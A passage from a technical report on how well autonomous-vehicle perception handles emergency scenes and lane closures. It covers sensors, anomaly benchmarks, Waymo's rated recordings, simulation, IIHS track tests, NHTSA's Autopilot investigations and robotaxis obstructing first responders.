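The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the network can use context as well as a human driver and that the camera can match the eye. Both assumptions are less certain around flashing lights. Human drivers also have trouble seeing past emergency lights, so a system that only matched their performance would still have some crashes that radar or lidar could prevent.

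Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software must choose between them when they disagree. Some evidence supports this. In the fusion tests, BEVFusion scored lower with lidar and bad images than with lidar alone. Ford made its cruise control ignore stopped vehicles because it was concerned about false radar echoes. But every model in the removal table scored highest with both sensors, and disagreement between sensors can reveal an error. A car with only cameras lacks this check and has to judge the quality of its images from the images themselves. NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's software does this in poor visibility.

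Cost is a stronger argument for leaving radar and lidar out of cars that people buy than out of robotaxis. Cheap cameras let a carmaker equip millions of cars, which record rare scenes such as lines of flares for training. Lidars once cost tens of thousands of dollars, but carmakers can now buy some for hundreds. If the extra sensors on a robotaxi cost $5,000 and last 300,000 km, they add less than 2 cents per kilometre. The robotaxi company also saves a driver's wage, and at Level 4 it has no driver in the car to catch a camera's mistake.

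Crash reports don't settle whether radar and lidar help. The BlueCruise cars had radar, but their cruise control was designed not to use it for stopped vehicles at that speed, so their crashes show little about what radar can do. NHTSA is also investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). A fair comparison would run the same software with and without the extra sensors on the same closures at night, after training each version for the sensors it has.

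### What more sensors can and can't fix

Radar and lidar help most with physical problems such as darkness, glare or an unknown distance. They help less with detecting small objects and very little with interpreting traffic rules. The table applies this to a closure at night.

| Problem for the camera | What radar can add | What lidar can add |
|---|---|---|
| A light bar hides a patrol car | Distance and speed, if the software keeps stationary echoes | Distance and shape |
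| The detector has no class for a wreck | An echo with a rough position | Shape and position |
| Smoke hides a stopped car | A view through the smoke | Some echoes, if the smoke is thin |
| A distant cone covers few pixels | Little, because plastic reflects radio waves poorly | A few points, more with reflective bands |
| A road flare lies on the asphalt | Little | Little until the car is close |
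| A row of cones closes the lane | Nothing about its meaning | More accurate cone positions |
| An officer waves traffic across a line | Movement, without its meaning | The officer's position and perhaps the arm |

Accurate positions make a row of cones easier to recognise. In the earlier taper example, the software needed about five cones to detect the slope because each cone's position had a sideways error of 0.3 m. If lidar cuts that error to 0.05 m, two neighbouring cones 20 m apart give the slope of 0.02 with an error of √2 × 0.05 / 20 = 0.0035. The car can then recognise the taper 60 m sooner, provided the lidar detects the cones and the software treats a slanting row as a lane closure.

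Waymo's cars had trouble with that last step and with the rule against passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a review on 6 November 2026 because the cars had continued to pass buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms after a software recall, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026).

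## How the gaps are measured with datasets, simulation and track tests

Closed lanes are so rare that they barely affect a driving system's average test score, and ranking two systems by that average can put them in the wrong order. If engineers run both systems on the same 10,000 scenes and 50 of them contain a closed lane, those 50 make up only 0.5% of the test.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
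| Ordinary scenes passed | 9,850 of 9,950 | 9,900 of 9,950 |
| Closed lanes handled correctly | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Share of all scenes passed | 98.95% | 99.05% |
| Average of the two categories | 94.5% | 54.7% |

System B has the better overall score but fails at nine out of ten closed lanes. Weighting the two categories equally reveals this failure, but the result then depends heavily on only 50 scenes. Researchers therefore collect rare scenes deliberately, or create them in simulation or on a test track.

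### Images of unexpected objects

Anomaly benchmarks are sets of road images in which people have marked the pixels of unexpected objects. An object usually counts as unexpected if it falls outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, the dataset used to train many of the tested networks.

Lost and Found, one of the older datasets, has 1,203 test frames showing small obstacles on the road, according to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026). Fishyscapes uses similar frames and adds a second set, Static, made by inserting foreign objects into city scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene, with images collected from the web, and another for small obstacles on the road.

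CODA, a dataset published in 2022, tests object detectors on unusual objects. It contains 1,500 scenes selected from existing driving datasets, with boxes drawn around about four such objects per scene. Detectors trained on ordinary driving data had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects.

Newer datasets fill some of the gaps. *SAFe* (2026) describes two of them, OoDIS and ISSU. OoDIS labels each unexpected object separately. ISSU is much larger and comes with its own training images, so researchers can test a network in both familiar and new surroundings. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) also covers STU, which extends the task to three-dimensional scenes.

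### AUROC and FPR95

An anomaly method's true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of anomalous pixels it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates.

Plotting the two rates against each other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The earlier comparison of run-time monitors used the same measure for whole images. Here it is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one, so a perfect method gets 1.

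FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to an FPR95 of 5%. That sounds low, but in a frame of 1,280 by 960 pixels it means

0.05 × 1,280 × 960 = 61,440

falsely flagged pixels, if nearly the whole frame is ordinary. With the 50° lens used earlier for images 1,280 pixels wide, a traffic cone at 105 m covers about 40 pixels. Even if the method catches 38 of them, only about one flagged pixel in 1,600 belongs to the cone.

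Average precision is more informative here because it falls when false alarms outnumber the real anomaly. The table gives some of the best recent results as percentages.

| Benchmark | Average precision | FPR95 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 97.97 | 0.04 | LARAD |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 93.12 | 0.06 | OoDDINO |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, larger anomalies | 96.59 | 2.51 | LARAD |

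The Lost and Found figures come from *OoDDINO* (2025) and the others from *LARAD* (2026). *LARAD* lists a slightly higher average precision on Lost and Found, 93.55, for PixOOD. The LARAD method reached only 77.81 there, 20 points below its score on Static. Inserted objects may be easier to find because the editing leaves traces, but the small size of the real obstacles may also contribute to the gap.

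Some methods do well without any extra training. One in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached an average precision of 92.83 on the track with larger anomalies, which leaves little room for improvement there.

Pixel scores also favour large objects. If an image shows an overturned trailer of 10,000 pixels and a cone of 60, a method that finds only the trailer catches 99.4% of the anomalous pixels but only half of the objects. Scores that count objects are lower. VL-Anomaly, the method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), has an object-level F1 of 48.7 out of 100 on the larger anomalies and 70.1 on the small obstacles.

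The usual protocol for Lost and Found scores only the road and sidewalk. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* also scores the full frame to show how a method behaves elsewhere. This matters at night, when a method may flag street lamps and lit signs beside the road, because the usual protocol does not count those false alarms.

The definition of an anomaly also excludes patrol cars, because cars are one of the 19 known classes. If a patrol car's emergency lights keep a network from detecting it, a test of unfamiliar objects doesn't count that serious failure.

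### Waymo's long-tail recordings

A test of driving scores the path a system chooses. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of rare situations from Waymo's vehicles, each with images from eight cameras. Software searched driving logs for situations such as a route change caused by road works, and people checked the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the software kept about 0.1% and people rejected 70% of that, leaving 0.03%.

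Two of the 11 categories are similar to the scenes this report covers. "Construction" includes closed roads and uniformed people directing traffic, and "special vehicles" includes emergency vehicles blocking the road after a crash.

The recorded path is only one of several acceptable ones, so Waymo had trained raters score three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. Raters start each path at 10 points, then deduct two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more for combined faults.

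The Rater Feedback Score compares a system's path with these three. If the rated path has *s* points, the system earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where *m* is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error and the lengthwise error, each divided by its allowed limit. For a car moving at 11 m/s or more, the limits after 5 s are 1.8 m sideways and 7.2 m lengthwise. A path within both limits keeps all the points. One that exceeds a limit by 20% drops from 10 points to 6.3. The system gets the best of its three results, averaged over the positions at 3 s and 5 s, and never less than 4.

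These limits are loose for a closed lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side. If the raters gave that path 10 points, a path 1.8 m closer to the cones after 5 s would also get 10, even though almost a metre of the car would be on the wrong side of the cones.

The minimum score of 4 also limits how much a failure lowers the average. Suppose a system scores 8.5 in each of 14 construction scenes, then drives into the closed lane in the fifteenth and scores 4. Its average is still (14 × 8.5 + 4) / 15 = 8.2.

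Waymo checked the ratings in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), the path with the best rater score was also the best on the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path with the best plain distance error. This supports the raters' judgement, but the simulated car followed the rated paths themselves, so the check doesn't show whether a system that strays 1.8 m from a good path deserves full marks.

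### The current leaders

Waymo ranks systems on hidden test scenes by their average score across the 11 categories, with each category weighted equally, which avoids the problem in the opening example. There is no formal competition in 2026, but the rankings remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published score, 8.135. Its method adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning affects its path. The previous best was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026).

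Such small differences are hard to interpret. *Poutine* (2025), which describes the winner of Waymo's 2025 challenge, reports that the paths the recorded vehicles drove score only 8.13 on the public validation scenes. Leading systems now match or beat that, so the score can barely measure further progress.

Results by category are more informative. *SWIFT* (2026) describes a system that scored 8.005 overall on the hidden test, with 8.45 for construction, 8.14 for special vehicles and 7.21 for "spotlight", a set of hand-picked difficult scenes. By this measure, construction is one of its easier categories. But most of the scenes come from city streets, and a score of 8.45 can include some complete failures.

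The public validation set is too small to settle the question. It has 15 scored moments in construction scenes and 25 with special vehicles. If the score for one construction scene falls from 10 to 4, the category score drops by 0.4 and the overall validation score by 0.04, which is most of the gap between the two leaders on the hidden test.

### Open loop and closed loop

Waymo's test is open loop, meaning the system plans a path but the recording plays on unchanged. In a closed-loop test, such as WZPlanner's simulated work zones, the car follows the plan, so a small steering error can grow or the system can correct it.

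A system can score well in open-loop tests while barely using its cameras. Xu and colleagues note that continuing the car's past motion does well on nuScenes without any camera images. AD-MLP, a network that likewise works from the car's own motion, completed none of the 220 routes successfully in the closed-loop test Bench2Drive, according to *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026).

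Seo and Joa ran versions of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator Alpasim, both open-loop and closed-loop. A closed-loop run passed if the car caused no collision and stayed on the road.

| Version | Open-loop error compared with the original | Closed-loop scenes passed | Collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 252 of 300 | 13 |
| Reasoning removed | 3.3% lower | 243 of 300 | 21 |
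| Reasoning adjusted at each step | 16.5% lower | 262 of 300 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning brought the planned paths closer to the recorded ones, but the car crashed more often when it had to follow the planned paths. This reversal is suggestive rather than certain because each scene was run only once, and chance could produce a difference of eight or nine scenes between two equally good versions if their results were independent.

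SWIFT shows a similar contrast between tests. On NAVSIM, where other vehicles don't react to the planned path, it scores 94.2, close to a human driver's 94.8. On Bench2Drive, a version trained for that benchmark successfully completes 56% of routes. That was among the best results in the paper's comparison, though some systems had a slightly higher success rate but a lower driving score.

Even a closed-loop test can miss the effect of slow computation. Bench2Drive normally pauses the simulated world while the system computes. When the SWIFT researchers let the world continue and delayed the commands, the success rate fell from 56% to 52% with a delay of 0.1 s, 17% with 0.5 s and 1% with 1 s. A slow vision-language model that scores well when the simulation pauses could therefore fail in traffic.

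Researchers can also build a test around particular skills, as in a driving exam. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) includes 84 cases in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. For many other skills, the study grades cases by how hard the car must brake or how quickly it must change lanes, and leaves out trivial or impossible cases.

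The same idea would work for a parked patrol car. At 30 m/s with a 1 s delay, a vehicle that first sees the patrol car at 150 m must brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop before reaching it, and one that first sees it at 90 m must brake at 7.5 m/s². A system that passes only the 150 m cases has much less margin than one that passes both, although a simple pass-or-fail test might count both systems as safe.

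### Changing one condition at a time

A perturbation test repeats the same scene with one or more conditions changed to find out which of them cause problems. In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST published a large test of this kind in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They had a car in the CARLA simulator approach a stop sign at 30 mph while they varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and placed objects such as a parked ambulance in the way.

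The researchers used five general object detectors to detect the sign. They calculated the car's stopping distance on a dry road as 25.55 m and required the detectors' average confidence score to reach 0.75 by that distance from the sign and stay at least that high. They tested 972 combinations of conditions in the first round and 1,056 in the second.

Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. The table shows some of the difficult cases.

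| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | When it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | Within 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | At about 12.5 m, after a dip from 0.68 to 0.55 |
| Low sun, heavy rain and fog, tree partly in the way | About 0.70 | By 19.55 m, then lost until about 8 m |

The dips matter as much as the delay, because a planner may stop braking when an object seems to disappear. The PaniCar recordings showed similar dips, as the score for a parked car rose and fell with its emergency lights.

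The pass mark is too strict because it averages the detectors' scores. If three detectors give the sign 0.95 and two miss it, the average is 0.57 and the case fails, although a car using any of the three would have seen the sign. The pass mark is also too lenient in rain, because Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road distance. By their formula, a car on wet asphalt could need about 51 m.

All five detectors were trained on COCO, with no further training for driving. The study is therefore better evidence of which conditions make detection hard than of how well any vehicle handles them. A small set of recordings from a real vehicle also showed worse detection in poor conditions, but the researchers treat these recordings as a qualitative check.

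They didn't vary flashing lights or road flares. A test of these could use the same method and change the flash rate, brightness and share of time the lamp is lit. It should report the longest gap in detection as well as the average confidence.

### Whether a simulated flare behaves like a real one

CARLA draws its scenes with a game engine, while Alpasim reconstructs them from recordings of real drives. A neural network learns the recorded scene and can then draw it from new positions. The results look realistic near the original path. But at a closed lane, the recording vehicle normally stayed out of the closure, so its cameras did not record the views needed to simulate a car that drives into it by mistake.

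Flashing lights are particularly hard to reconstruct because many methods assume that a surface keeps the same brightness from frame to frame. Unless the designers model the flashes separately, the network may turn a light bar into a steady lamp of medium brightness or a blur. Generated video doesn't need a recording, but its flashes are not guaranteed to have the timing of a real lamp.

The range of brightness a simulator can store also matters. An ordinary digital image has 256 levels, which gives a ratio of 255 to 1, or 48 dB, if the values are proportional to light. By the earlier estimate, a road flare is 700,000 times as bright as dark asphalt, or 117 dB. A reflection inside the lens with one ten-thousandth of the flare's brightness could still be 70 times as bright as the asphalt. If the simulator stores the flare as 255, that reflection has a value of 0.03, which rounds to zero.

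A convincing simulation has to start with physical brightness and then model the lens, the exposure control and the sensor. It must also let the light change within a frame. Software that calculates the lighting once per frame can show a lamp that flashes once a second, but not the bright bands that a rolling shutter produces or the dark patches in merged exposures.

Engineers can check a simulator by filming a real flare or light bar and recreating the scene in simulation. If an object detector's score swings between 0.9 and 0.4 on the recording but stays at 0.9 in the simulation, the simulation lacks whatever caused the swings. If the scores match, engineers can use the simulator with that camera and light to test distances and speeds that would be dangerous on a road. None of the simulation studies above reports such a comparison for flares or strobes, so their results are weak evidence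 about either.

### Reflective clothing on a test track

A track test avoids the question of realism because it uses a real car, real light and the same software that customers have. The most relevant is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports how three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, responded to an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark.

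Each car approached at 25 mph. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Researchers ran the test with no road lighting, with 10 lux on the crosswalk, and with the federally recommended 20 lux. The table shows the average speed reduction with low beams for the two cars that struggled.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
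|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers because the moving pattern looks like a person. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed to about 4 mph for a dummy dressed in black but hit the one wearing strips at the full 25 mph.

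The Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%. Its system relies on a pair of cameras, so reflective clothing is a solvable problem for cameras. IIHS doesn't know why the other two failed. The strips may have been so bright in the headlamps that the image no longer contained a human outline, or the detectors' training data may have included few people dressed that way.

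Before this test, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's night-time assessment, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. A carmaker can tune a system to pass a known test, and changing the dummy's clothes then shows how narrowly that success applies.

IIHS says it ran "multiple trials" but doesn't say how many, so the uncertainty of each percentage is unknown. Some results are also odd, such as the CR-V doing better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. Road workers' reflective strips usually sit on bright orange or yellow clothing, which IIHS didn't test. The tests also measured automatic emergency braking, which is a last resort and separate from the software that steers a Level 2 car or a robotaxi.

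AAA, the American motoring organisation, has since tested clothing that roadside-assistance crews wear. The clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. AAA also found that the systems it tested avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, compared with none in 2019, so the problem in the IIHS test may be smaller in newer cars, but it hasn't disappeared.

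Staging a closed lane would be just as practical. Testers could lay out real road flares and cones, put a working light bar on a soft dummy car and record the distance at which the test vehicle first slows. They should also run the test with the flares but no car, and with the car but no flares, to find out whether the vehicle responds to the warning or only to the obstacle.

### How many scenes are enough

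Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of all closed lanes. The probability that it handles *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, if the scenes are independent and picked at random. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough scenes to push this probability down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 scenes. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, which gives 3,000 here. The table instead calculates the rate from the sizes of some of the tests above, assuming that a system passed every scene.

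| Scenes without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out |
|---|---|
| 15, the construction moments in Waymo's validation set | Above 18% |
| 84, the cases with a stopped vehicle in the lane | Above 3.5% |
| 300, the closed-loop runs in Alpasim | Above 1% |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% |

If the system fails in one scene, testers need more scenes, about 4,740 in total, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They must also set the number in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding scenes until the result looks good.

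The scenes have to differ as well. Driving through ten closures 300 times each produces 3,000 passes, but they are closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000. Failures can cluster, as in Waymo's recall, where the seven Bay Area cases all happened on one day.

Collecting so many real scenes takes a long time. If a car passes a line of road flares once every million km, as in the earlier fleet example, 3,000 lines require 3 billion km of driving. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would need about 270 years. A fleet of customers' cars that drives 40 million km a day would need 75 days, but any major software update could change the failure rate and require a new count.

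Even 1 failure in 1,000 may be too many, because that fleet would then mishandle a line of flares about every 25 days.

### What each method can establish

The methods answer different questions, so a good result from one can't replace another.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly benchmark | Whether a network marks unfamiliar objects in similar images | Whether the vehicle would slow down or change lanes |
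| Human-rated recordings | Whether the planned path resembles one that people approve of | What happens after the first mistake |
| Perturbation test | Which conditions make detection worse | How often those conditions occur on the road |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether small errors grow into a collision | Whether a real camera would record the same images |
| Track test | How a particular car behaves in the staged scene | How it behaves at closures with a different layout |

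One repeatable failure on a track is enough to show that a car has a problem, as with the reflective strips, but a few passes rule out only very high failure rates. To cover more cases, a carmaker could stage a few closures with real flares, check its simulator against the recordings, and then simulate thousands of varied closures. A regulator could ask for the track recordings and their comparison with the simulator before accepting the simulated results.

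## What crashes, recalls and incident reports show

A crash on a real road, like a track test, raises no question of realism, but nobody controls the conditions, and the public learns only what the carmaker, the police or the regulator releases. In the United States, the evidence comes mainly from four kinds of records.

| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash reports | Crashes in which an automated system was active shortly before impact | Distance driven, near misses and blocked ambulances |
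| Defect investigations | Video, vehicle data and the maker's answers about selected crashes | Crashes nobody reported, and much of what the maker calls confidential |
| Recalls | The maker's account of a defect and its remedy | Whether the remedy works |
| Police, fire and city reports | Blocked roads and other trouble, with or without a crash | What the software detected |

In a June letter, two US senators complained that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA describes the mandatory crash reports as an early warning of defects and doesn't adjust them for distance driven. The senators also objected that Tesla is the only reporting company that regularly redacts its crash details.

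A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars send crash data mainly when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). A freeway crash into a parked fire engine will usually set off the airbags, so Tesla is more likely to learn of it than of a minor collision. But a severe impact can break the antenna that sends the data.

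### Eleven crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after eleven crashes at scenes where first responders were already at work. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) reports that most of the crashes happened after dark and that the scenes included emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and cones. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Either Autopilot or its cruise control was active on the approach to each crash. The summary doesn't list the warning devices present at each crash, so it can't show how many of the cars passed a flare.

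In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. The agency dropped one crash, in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others, some involving road-maintenance trucks. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers the resulting 16 crashes, all on freeways or similar roads.

In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 s before impact. A car at 30 m/s travels 240 m in that time, twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. In the eleven crashes with enough vehicle data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 s before impact. All eleven cars had registered hands on the wheel, and Autopilot had alerted only two of the drivers in the last five minutes. The drivers had apparently passed the system's attention check without watching the road.

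In most of the 16 crashes, the car gave a collision warning just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. So some part of the software had usually detected the obstacle, but too late to prevent the crash. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, when a car travelling at 30 m/s is less than 30 m from the obstacle.

Several faults could produce this sequence, and the late warning alone doesn't distinguish between them. Flashing lights may have hidden the parked vehicle from the detector until the last moment. The software may have placed the vehicle on the shoulder, or the cruise control may have ignored it because it was stationary, as Ford's did in the BlueCruise crashes.

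### What NHTSA concluded about drivers

NHTSA changed the subject line of its analysis from "Autopilot & First Responder Scenes" to "Autopilot System Driver Controls" before closing it on 25 April 2024. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the car hit something in its path. In another 145, the car lost control on a slippery road, and 111 happened after the driver accidentally disengaged Autopilot's steering.

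The frontal collisions killed 14 people. For 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 |
| Less than 2 s | 8 |

A car moving at 30 m/s travels 150 m in 5 s, so an alert driver could have stopped in more than half of these crashes. But in the 135 crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

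NHTSA blamed this partly on the design. It called Tesla an outlier among Level 2 systems because Autopilot had weak checks on the driver and few limits on its use. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and then switched the steering assistance off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed automatically, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved.

This is strong evidence about driver attention, since it draws on vehicle data and video from many crashes and the pattern appeared in every version of Tesla's hardware. It doesn't show how often attentive drivers intervened to prevent a crash while Autopilot was on, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash report.

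### What the investigation left unsaid about perception

The final figures don't show how many of the 211 frontal collisions happened at emergency scenes. NHTSA says only that the group includes the crashes that prompted the investigation. The totals therefore don't show whether Autopilot did worse at flares and flashing lights than at ordinary stopped cars.

In October 2021, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. It also asked Tesla and other carmakers how their systems detect first-responder scenes, and its staff compared how the systems detect objects and events on the road. The closing documents contain neither the carmakers' answers nor the results of that comparison.

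They also don't show whether the emergency-light update worked. One crash on NHTSA's list happened in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, three months after the letter about the update, but NHTSA didn't say which software the car was running, so we can't tell whether it had the update.

The largest investigation of these crashes offers very little to a carmaker trying to build a better detector. The agency came closest to naming a technical cause in remarking that severe crashes follow when an inattentive driver meets something beyond Autopilot's abilities. It gave "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning" as examples. It may not have needed to go further, because a finding about driver controls applied to every car with Autopilot, whatever had gone wrong in the cameras.

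### Recall 23V838

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, for 2,031,220 vehicles. According to Digital Trends, it did so without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two, so that the steering and cruise control switch off together
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
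- closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in two models

None of these helps the cameras detect a patrol car. If the remedy works, it works by making the driver look up.

Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the vehicles, or 98.8%, according to the January 2026 edition of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*. NHTSA is examining whether the update reduced crashes in a separate inquiry, RQ24009, which it opened on the day it closed the main investigation.

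NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes, nine of them frontal collisions, in cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera, it found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. Owners had to switch on the single-pull option and could switch it off, even while driving.

The 20 crashes are too few to show whether the recall worked. NHTSA's earlier count had 68 frontal collisions in about a year, or between five and six a month. The later count had nine in the four and a half months after the recall, or two a month. This apparent large improvement is uncertain because the later count was preliminary, not every car received the update at once, and nobody outside Tesla knows how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison,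 but none appears to be public.

There was also no public sign by early December 2026 that NHTSA had closed RQ24009. A timeline Digital Trends published after the Fairfield crash lists the inquiry's opening date but no outcome. RQ24009 excludes Full Self-Driving (FSD), the system the Fairfield driver said he was using, so even a finding that the remedy works wouldn't resolve the questions about that crash. NHTSA is examining FSD in poor visibility separately, in EA26002.

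### The July 2026 letter

The Autopilot documents repeatedly discuss the driver, but for driverless vehicles NHTSA had to address the software. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of these vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

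The agency called this a functional insufficiency and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

How often these encounters happen depends on the distance driven. Suppose, as in the earlier fleet example, that a car passes a line of road flares once every million km. A person who drives 20,000 km a year would pass one every 50 years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 km a day, would pass one about every 40 hours. A developer can't treat that as a remote possibility, even if each car seldom passes one.

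The letter is weak evidence about perception. NHTSA didn't name any companies, say how many incidents there were or describe any individual case. It also didn't separate failures of recognition from failures of response.

Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter set no performance standard and wasn't a binding rule. NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. Neither the agency nor the companies appear to have published an account of those meetings or of any promises made there.

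The public steps that followed were mostly preparation for later rules. On 30 July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The agency also opened a public docket for new guidance on subjects including responder interactions and remote assistance. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued.

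A bill in Congress would go further by requiring NHTSA to set minimum standards within two years for how driverless vehicles support responders. Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance in the current Congress.

### When responders had to move the car

The best-documented incidents involve Waymo, which has the largest robotaxi fleet in the country. By March 2026, TechCrunch had found at least six emergencies in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

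One was a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, at the start of that month, where a stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the ambulance service as saying the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

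Another robotaxi got stuck among stopped cars near a fire in Redwood City, California. Waymo's remote staff couldn't free it, and a highway patrol officer eventually drove it away, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

In June 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion in Dallas. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) adds that the remote agent caused a delay by asking for an officer's identification. That detail comes from an AI-generated summary and needs checking against the original reports. The Next Web separately reports that an officer moved the car.

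In these cases the car was in the way, which is a different problem from driving past flares into a closed lane. A robotaxi may stop because it has detected that something is wrong and has no safe path. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quotes San Francisco's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, as saying of Waymo's cars, "Their default is to freeze". A better flare detector might even make such a car stop more often.

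In the same article, Austin police commander William White described something closer to a perception problem. He said the cars often fail to recognise or respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told responders. He has seen many of these encounters, but from outside the car he can't tell whether the software missed the gesture or misread it.

Complaints have continued since NHTSA's letter. On 14 September, a hotel guest in Austin filmed a slow stand-off between an empty Waymo and a fire engine that was trying to enter the driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026). One video can't show whether such encounters are becoming more or less common.

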